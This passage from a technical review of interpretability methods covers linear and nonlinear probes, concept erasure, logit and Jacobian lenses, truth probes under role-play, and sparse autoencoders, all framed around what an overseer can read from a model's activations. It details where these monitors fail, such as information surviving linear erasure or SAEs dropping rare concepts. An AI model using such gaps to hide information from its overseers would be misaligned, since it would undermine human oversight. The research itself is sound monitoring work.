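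It is better to hold the correlate fixed where possible. Steier took 38,784 pairs of molecules with the same formula and trained a linear classifier to say which had the larger gap between two electron energy levels. The classifier can't rely on composition, which is identical within each pair. It was right 94.6% of the time when given the residuals of the best network, which had been trained to predict that gap.

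The equivalent for a language model is a baseline that uses the words themselves. Pimentel and colleagues measured how well probes could name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. In English, the relation had an entropy of 4.48 bits. Plain vectors for the two words reduced it to 1.00, and BERT's activations reduced it to 0.45. BERT's advantage was about 12% of the original entropy, the largest among eleven languages. A probe meant to detect grammar can also rely on the meaning of words. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on probing, describes a control that replaces the content words with invented ones but keeps the grammar. If the probe's score drops sharply, the probe was probably relying on meaning.

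When the label concerns the model's own answer, the baseline needs access to that answer too. If an overseer trains a probe to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and the wrong ones in the dataset are usually longer, the probe may succeed only because activations from the end of an answer will reflect its length. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer can use length too, so the probe has to beat that classifier's score, especially in verification tasks, where the answer under test is part of the input. In the logic experiment, the model's one-word answer was useless as a baseline because it was always YES. Beating such a baseline shows only that the probe adds something to that one word.

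### Information that a task doesn't need

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could find a property that was useless for the model's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

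The team then used probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probes were 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training, with chance at 50%. Results were similar for other networks and properties. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, the accuracy for tense after ordinary training fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even so, the team found that networks that learned their word vectors from scratch encoded properties their task didn't require.

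### Removing the information

These experiments manipulate training, which an overseer usually can't do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead remove a property from a trained model's activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task.

The procedure trains a linear probe for the property, removes all variation in the activations along the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on the result. It repeats these steps until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Because deleting any part of an activation vector may do damage, the team also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

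They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Accuracy of linear probe | Directions removed | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
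| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4, so BERT's last step evidently depends on that information. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word prediction worsened after removal.

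The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relation back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 74%, which suggests that they had removed other information too. Doing the same for the 12 parts of speech brought accuracy to 97%.

The finding about phrases is also limited, because BERT could see the words it was predicting in these tests. When the team hid those words, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random removal did. Another limit is that the test applies only to the last layer, and the paper suggests that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries.

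Removing information can also fail to show whether a model uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with separate pathways for generating and understanding images. Removing a single direction associated with image generation made the models worse at spatial puzzles written in words, and did much less harm to their performance on logic puzzles. Probes could also decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but nothing the researchers removed there affected spatial puzzles in particular. The damage was general because the spatial information was entangled with other things the model needed, so the result does not show that the model ignores that information.

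### Truth probes and a scholar from 1500

Overseers care most about properties such as truth. A linear truth probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones, and it defines a direction in activation space along which its score for "true" rises. If a model's answers depended on that direction, measuring the model's activations along it would be a promising way to catch false answers.

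Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this with role-play. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, they judged true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. The truth probes' readings also shifted toward "true". An obvious explanation is that the persona changes what the model represents as true, which in turn changes its answer.

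In that case, removing the truth directions should have undone most of the persona's effect, but it undid only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Ghosh, who used only linear probes, concludes that some other feature that the persona creates must produce the answers, but is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect itself. This caution is sensible because a nonlinear trace of truth, like the squared oxygen counts, could survive the removal of every linear one, and the model might also hold a second copy in some other direction. The experiment shows that the answers depend little on these particular directions, but leaves open whether they depend on some other representation of truth.

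It is also unclear how much role-play changes a model's representation of truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, point out that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then assert the opposite when it plays Aristotle. They use linear truth probes to study whether such role-play changes only the model's outputs or also what it represents as true. Part of any shift in the readings might come from the probe itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, which affects how well probes for it work. If the same holds for truth, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant may not measure quite the same thing when the model plays a scholar from 1500.

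### Simple probes or the best available?

Many researchers use only linear or nearly linear probes, because the less a probe can compute, the more the model must have computed already for the probe to succeed. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective they tested, and they suspected that larger probes draw distinctions the model doesn't make. Their neural network probe often labeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They thought it might have combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

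Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend using the most accurate probe available, reject the restriction. They see no difference between a probe that finds the information and one that learns the task. They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing. But memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. As for the plural names, the neural network made fewer mistakes overall, so they expect simpler probes to mislead more often.

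*Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position. It treats a probe's accuracy and simplicity as two goals and compares the trade-offs between them that different representations allow, because a researcher can game either goal if it is the only one.

I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

Probes can be used to study how a model represents a property or what an overseer can learn from its activations. Suppose a layer stores two bits but not their exclusive-or. A small neural network can recover the exclusive-or from that layer, but a linear probe can't. An overseer who needs the answer should use the neural network. A researcher who wants to know whether the layer has already computed the exclusive-or learns more from the linear probe's failure, because the neural network would succeed either way.

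A claim about how the model works needs controls and interventions, even when the probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of the random labels, and Ghosh's linear directions predicted answers even though the answers barely depended on those directions. An overseer who uses the most accurate probe available still has to compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. If the two do equally well, the activations give the overseer nothing useful beyond the text.

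An overseer may also have a practical reason to ask how a probe succeeds. A probe that has memorized which words go with which labels tends to fail on new data, because it works only when the same words appear.

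## What do more expressive probes find that linear probes miss?

An expressive probe helps an overseer only if models store some information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The amount depends on how models arrange their activations and on which labels researchers train the probe to predict.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property researchers try to measure, such as how positive a film review is. The further an activation vector extends along a feature's direction, the more of that feature it represents.

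In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks linearly represent every feature they use, from a weak version, that networks linearly represent some features. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak version has a lot of support but is very hard to refute, because a failure for one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models.

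A linear probe can detect some groupings of points on a circle but not others. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a probe with one weighted sum per day can identify them all. But no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, so a linear probe would fail to distinguish those two groups.

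One reason a network might favor directions is that the parts of a transformer communicate through weighted sums. Attention copies information between tokens with linear maps, and the unembedding, the matrix at the end of the network, is also a linear map, which turns the last activations into a score for each token. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any feature read through a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context. If the map computes w·h from the activations h, only the part of h along w can affect the result, and w depends on the model's weights, not on the context. However, the theorem covers only features that the paper defines as linearly decodable, so it explains why those features have stable directions but doesn't show that every feature has a direction.

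In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a neural network as its output layer instead of the usual linear one. In some runs, the output network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In others, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows, but doesn't require, codes that linear probes can't read. The middle layers of an ordinary transformer also pass their results to nonlinear computations, and Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs in favor of linear codes apply only to the last layer.

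Even if a network stores every feature as a direction, a linear probe may not be able to read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activations as a sum of directions a₁, …, a_m, each multiplied by the strength z of its feature. A linear probe for feature i, with weights b_i, then outputs

b_i·h = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i·a_j), summed over all j ≠ i

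The second term is interference from other features. Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, and it can add up when many features are active together. If at most k features are active at once, the number of dimensions that linear probes need grows roughly as k². For a nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features matching the activations, the number grows only as k. Both numbers also grow with the logarithm of the total number of features. Adding an activation function to the end of a linear probe barely helps.

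### Othello and the choice of labels

The best-known case of a nonlinear probe succeeding where a linear one failed comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue games with legal moves, giving it only lists of moves and not the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

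The team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% or more for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, compared with 26% for the random network. When the team adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

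A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
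| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

They also changed the model's moves by adding the linear probe's directions to its activations. After they flipped one disc this way, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the new board, compared with 2.72 without the change. The earlier team's more elaborate method averaged 0.12 errors.

Linear probes failed on the original labels because a disc's color is the product of two quantities. Let s be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for an empty square. Then s × m is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. As with the exclusive-or of two bits, no weighted sum of s and m can compute the product, but a hidden layer let the probe combine them. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is roughly what one would expect if it recognized empty squares, which made up about 53% of the total, and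 guessed the color of every disc.

The choice of labels is therefore part of the decoding method. An overseer who knows whose turn it is can run the linear "mine" and "yours" probe and swap its answers on White's turns. Together, the probe and the swap form a nonlinear decoder for black and white. When a linear probe fails, the model may represent the same facts under another description. Othello has few natural descriptions to try, but for a vaguer property, nobody may know which one the model uses. An expressive probe can sometimes find the right combination without anyone having to name it.

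### Reading activations through a lens

Some linear readers don't need labels because they reuse the model's own output layer. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to a middle layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs no further training, so apart from the normalization it is a set of linear probes with fixed weights. It can read only information that is already in the format of the model's output.

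The *tuned lens* allows for changes of format between layers. It first passes the activations through a linear map with an offset, trained separately for each layer so that the resulting token scores match the model's final output. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also uses one linear map per layer but derives it differently. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities, showing how much each number in one vector changes in response to a small change in each number of another. For layer ℓ, the lens averages the sensitivity of the final activations h_final to the activations h_ℓ:

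J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers a thousand prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onward. The lens then multiplies h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applies the usual final normalization and unembedding. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The tuned and Jacobian lenses are about equally flexible, and both are more flexible than the logit lens. An ordinary linear probe is even more flexible for the property it is trained on, because training can fit its weights to that property alone, whereas a lens must use the same map for the whole vocabulary.

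How researchers choose the map strongly affects what a lens shows. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 internally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. According to the paper, the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the model's eventual output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, offers an explanation. A map fitted to predict the final layer picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including results that the model hasn't computed yet. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much of that further computation.

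A method for reading activations can improve without becoming more expressive. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which computes separate Jacobians for different clusters of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens, but it is still a single linear map at each layer. Both lenses work with individual tokens, so concepts that need several tokens are harder to read.

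### Measuring the gap

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared several decoders on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or the first letter of a word, in six models, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model. A decoder passed if the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases, which is a low bar. Nadaf also tried to steer the models into performing each task by adding a vector to their activations.

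| Weakest decoder that passed | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Restricted tuned lens | 1 |
| Small neural network | 5 |
| None, although steering worked | 5 |

The paper lists one combination, first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama, under both the tuned lens and the neural network, so the table covers 71 different combinations. Steering and the logit lens both failed on the remaining combination, which was on Mistral.

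The neural network's largest gain was in finding first letters in an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Its top ten answers included the correct letter 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens. A control network trained on shuffled answers reached 35%.

The neural network may have beaten the lenses because it was trained on the task, not because it was nonlinear. Nadaf's tuned lens could only rescale and shift each number in the activations, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary linear probe, so these results don't show that five combinations needed a nonlinear probe.

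The five combinations that no decoder could read are also ambiguous. Three involved the colors of objects. Ten guesses cover most common colors, and networks trained on shuffled answers did at least as well as those trained on real ones, so the test could hardly have detected the information even if it was easy to extract. Successful steering doesn't show that the answer was already in the activations, either. Nadaf interprets the steering vectors as instructions, such as "give the first letter", which later layers carry out. The decoders worked on activations without those instructions, where the model may not have computed the answer yet.

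*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) made a similar comparison in Gemma-2-2B. On geography questions, the logit lens ranked the correct token first at most 28% of the time, while a small neural network placed before the same unembedding did so 100% of the time. For arithmetic, the figures were 69% and 90%. Tuned lenses could read the answers only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, which Billa takes as evidence of nonlinear encoding. But Gemma answered only 60% of the geography questions correctly, so the small network may have learned some geography from its training examples.

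Billa also found that steering works best for concepts the logit lens can read, which seems to contradict Nadaf. The results may differ because Billa's vectors pushed a model toward one particular answer, such as "Paris", while Nadaf's pushed toward a kind of task.

A nonlinear probe can also do no better than a linear one. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that process speech, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. Linear probes identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy at the best layers, even for speakers they hadn't been trained on. Three of the models could also describe a speaker's tone in words, but they were right only 20% to 54% of the time.

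The team also trained a neural network with 256 hidden units at each of 19 layers. Its accuracy averaged 1.0 point below the linear probe's, ranging from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher. A network like this can closely imitate a linear probe, so its lower scores must come from how training selected it or how well it transferred to new speakers. The recordings included only four speakers, so the larger probe could easily have learned their individual quirks.

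### More capacity or a wider view

The speech study averaged each recording's activations over time before training either probe, so neither could use information about when a speaker laughed. A probe is more expressive if it has more *capacity*, meaning it can compute more complicated functions of its input, or a wider *span*, meaning it takes in more tokens or layers.

A probe's span matters because models store information across different tokens and layers. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", which comes before the words that show which fact is relevant. That token's activations may therefore represent both "basketball" and "Chicago". A probe on the last token can use only what attention has copied to that position. Some probes learn which tokens and layers to focus on, and researchers have tested them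 at detecting lies.

Even a linear probe is large if it reads many layers and tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe that reads every layer of a 100-token text has 13.1 million weights. By Cover's result, it could fit any labeling of up to 13.1 million texts whose activations are in general position.

A probe with a wide span can also fail if it lacks capacity. Suppose a probe has to tell whether two tokens agree, for example whether a subject and a verb are both singular or both plural. As with the color of an Othello disc, the answer depends on a product, and each token stores one factor. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tested probes on an agreement task across tokens in several sizes of the Pythia language model. Probes that could multiply two weighted sums had an AUROC 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than linear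 probes.

### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

There are endless nonlinear families to choose from. Lee and Kondor narrow the choice by asking which families would give the same results if a model stored the same information in different coordinates. Imagine two models that produce identical output scores for every input. Under mild conditions, their final activations must be related by an affine map, which is an invertible linear transformation followed by a shift:

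h′ = Ah + b

Since the models are indistinguishable from the outside, a probe family shouldn't find a property in one and miss it in the other. For every probe f on the first model, the family should also contain the probe that undoes the change of coordinates and then applies f:

f′(h′) = f(A⁻¹(h′ − b))

Linear probes with a constant term pass this test. The decision trees that Steier trained on molecular data don't, because they split on one coordinate at a time, and a rotation mixes the coordinates. Probes restricted to a few products of coordinates also fail. After a 45-degree rotation, the single product x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/2, which contains two products, u² and v².

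To keep probes simple, Lee and Kondor add the condition that the family must consist of all weighted sums of some fixed, finite set of functions (a finite-dimensional linear space). They prove that the only families meeting both conditions, apart from the one containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Quadratic probes, at degree 2, can also multiply pairs of activation values, and could read whether a piece is black or white from the Othello model's activations if the model stores whose turn it is as a direction.

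A full quadratic probe on 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore use a smaller version that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear term:

f(x) = α(v·x + b)(w·x + c) + (a linear probe)

This smaller family also survives any affine change of coordinates, although it isn't a linear space.

Symmetry alone doesn't rule out neural network probes. A family of networks with a fixed number of hidden units also stays the same under these changes of coordinates, because the first layer's weights can absorb them. The theorem excludes such networks only because they don't form a finite-dimensional linear space. Adding two of them can require twice as many hidden units. That condition comes from a preference for simple probes, not from the symmetry. Lee and Kondor also derive the symmetry only for the final layer. Their argument is a good reason to avoid probes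 that depend on arbitrary coordinates when making claims about a model's representation, but it doesn't give an overseer a reason to reject a neural network that predicts better on new cases.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure shows most clearly how much a linear probe can miss. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes activations so that no linear probe can extract a chosen concept. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the average activation vectors of the two groups. Let μ be the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activation values vary together. If Σ is invertible, LEACE replaces each vector x with

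x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The two groups then have exactly the same average, and no other affine map achieves this with a smaller mean squared change to the activations.

If two groups have the same average activation vector, no linear probe can distinguish them with lower expected log loss than a reader that ignores the activations. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so both groups get the same average score. As in the exclusive-or example, giving every case that average score would produce an expected log loss no higher than the probe's.

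LEACE also removes few directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 from BERT before linear probes could no longer identify 12 parts of speech. LEACE needs to remove at most 11, one fewer than the number of classes.

Nonlinear probes may still find the concept easily. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 for one group and −3 or 3 for the other, with equal probability. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would leave the activation unchanged and a linear probe would learn nothing from it. Squaring the activation gives 1 for the first group and 9 for the second, which separates them perfectly.

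To defeat quadratic probes as well, an eraser would have to equalize the two groups' covariances as well as their averages. The same argument about average scores applies to polynomials of any degree. For degree 3, the averages of all products of up to three activation values must match. Matching at each higher degree defeats more probes, but if the activations are bounded, the concept disappears in Shannon's sense only when these averages match at every degree, which makes the two groups' distributions identical.

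The same limit applies to a test on the Othello model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a linear probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels. They concluded that the model has only one representation of the board. But the retrained probe was also linear, so the result rules out only a second linear representation. A nonlinear probe might still recover the board.

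In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to erase nonlinear information. A kernel method works like a linear probe on a large set of nonlinear functions of the activations, so erasing a concept from those functions can stop some nonlinear probes from finding it. They could prevent a probe with a particular kernel from predicting the concept, but the protection didn't transfer to other kinds of nonlinear probe. A developer who claims to have erased a concept therefore has to say which probes can no longer find it.

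## What do sparse autoencoders preserve and lose?

A probe needs labeled examples of the property it should detect, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept the model represents.

### The encoder and the dictionary

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of feature values, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

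z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are directions in activation space, and together they form the dictionary. The two b terms are learned constants, and f sets low values to zero. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

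For example, if activations have two numbers and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both versions rebuild it perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so the penalty favors using one feature. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can find that feature by taking the vector's dot product with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and keeping the largest.

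The SAE does worse on the vector (3, 3). Its products are 3, 3 and 4.2, so the SAE keeps the third feature and rebuilds the vector as (2.52, 3.36). The squared error is only 2% of the vector's squared length. But (2.52, 3.36) has the same feature values as (3, 3), so a reader that sees only the features can't tell the two vectors apart.

### Less information, but easier to read

The data processing inequality implies that an SAE's features can't contain more Shannon information about any property than the activations do. They may contain less, as the example shows.

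However, the features may contain more information for a limited reader. Suppose an overseer can read only one number and wants to know how far a vector extends along (0.6, 0.8). Neither coordinate alone is enough to determine this, but the third feature can give the answer directly. Researchers test this with *k-sparse probes*, which are linear probes restricted to k features. Because f is nonlinear, an SAE can in principle help an unrestricted linear probe too. The two hidden units that solved the exclusive-or problem, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), have the same form as SAE features. But the training loss favors features that reconstruct activations well, whether or not they make a given property easy to read.

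*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a property is contained in a single feature. In a linear autoencoder, rotating the features and adjusting the decoder to match leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose two features are independently +1 or −1, and the first is the property of interest. After a 45-degree rotation, each new feature is zero half the time. A probe on either one alone is 75% accurate and recovers half a bit of information about the property, while a probe on both recovers the full bit. The paper doesn't argue that training rotates features this way. But the rotated pair is sparser, since only one of the two is active at a time, so a sparsity penalty would favor the rotated features here, even though they are worse for the overseer.

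### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector x − x̂ for hundreds of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear regression on the original activations explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Random noise would be hard to predict this way, so SAEs seem to miss whole subspaces of the activations. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers of Gemma, the part of the activations that neither the SAE nor the regression could explain stayed roughly constant as SAEs got larger, which suggests that increasing SAE size alone won't recover it.

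Variance doesn't reliably indicate which properties an SAE loses, because a property can depend on a direction with little variance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) constructs two reconstructions of the same activations with equal sparsity and equal squared error. One distorts the first coordinate and the other the second, so each is better for a different linear probe. On GPT-2 Small, adding a loss term that penalizes changes in linear probes' predictions reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% with no increase in reconstruction error. In a test on Pythia, the added term didn't improve probes restricted to a few features.

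A more direct test is to train one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with probes for harmful intent in users' prompts. On test prompts like those in training, the reconstruction probe scored only 0.002 lower than the probe on the original activations. On prompts from new sources, with new tricks for getting past a model's refusals, it scored 0.048 lower. The reconstructions had kept enough information to classify familiar kinds of prompts but lost some that the probe needed for unfamiliar ones.

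### Concepts too rare for a feature

Training puts little pressure on an SAE to represent rare concepts, because omitting a concept raises the average error roughly in proportion to how often the concept occurs. To test how much this matters, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. The most common direction was up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

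Real models show a similar pattern. In a 2024 Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Anthropic researchers trained an SAE with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

When Korznikov and colleagues made all directions in the artificial data equally common, one SAE design still recovered only 3 of 3,200, so frequency wasn't the only problem. That design nevertheless explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

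### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may split even a common concept across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had two features for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for lower case. This is called *feature splitting*, and it does little harm if the overseer finds both features.

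*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that looked like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) This feature didn't fire on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, switching the feature off had little effect.

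This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with two features gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues made one concept active 25% of the time and a second active 5% of the time, always together with the first. The SAE learned a feature for the first concept that did not activate when the second was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases.

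"A is for Absorption" examines SAE features that appear to detect a word's first letter. One such feature generally fired on words starting with "s" but not on "short", because a feature specific to that word had absorbed the first-letter information. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and no single feature matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. A reader that used all the features could still have recovered the first letter of "short", but an overseer watching only the apparently reliable "starts with s" feature would have missed it.

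### SAE features against ordinary probes

A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might beat a linear probe on raw activations when data are poor, because it has fewer ways to fit noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression, nearest neighbors, decision trees, a neural network and regression on the activations' main directions of variation.

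The team picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two picks on test data. Reporting the best of many SAE probes on test data would have favored SAEs by luck.

| Condition | How the team created it | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
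| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Translations, altered names and similar changes | Worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In one failure under shifted data, a feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

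An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. When the baselines could use the whole text too, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

The harmful-intent experiment had a similar outcome. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on new prompts. Extra training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, including that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. They gave SAE research a lower priority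 after these results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

Tests from 2026 mostly confirm these results. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, so every concept was linear. SAE features still performed poorly as probes, as they do in real language models, so this weakness can occur without nonlinear concepts. In October, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but was only marginally better than them on Kantamneni's 113 datasets.

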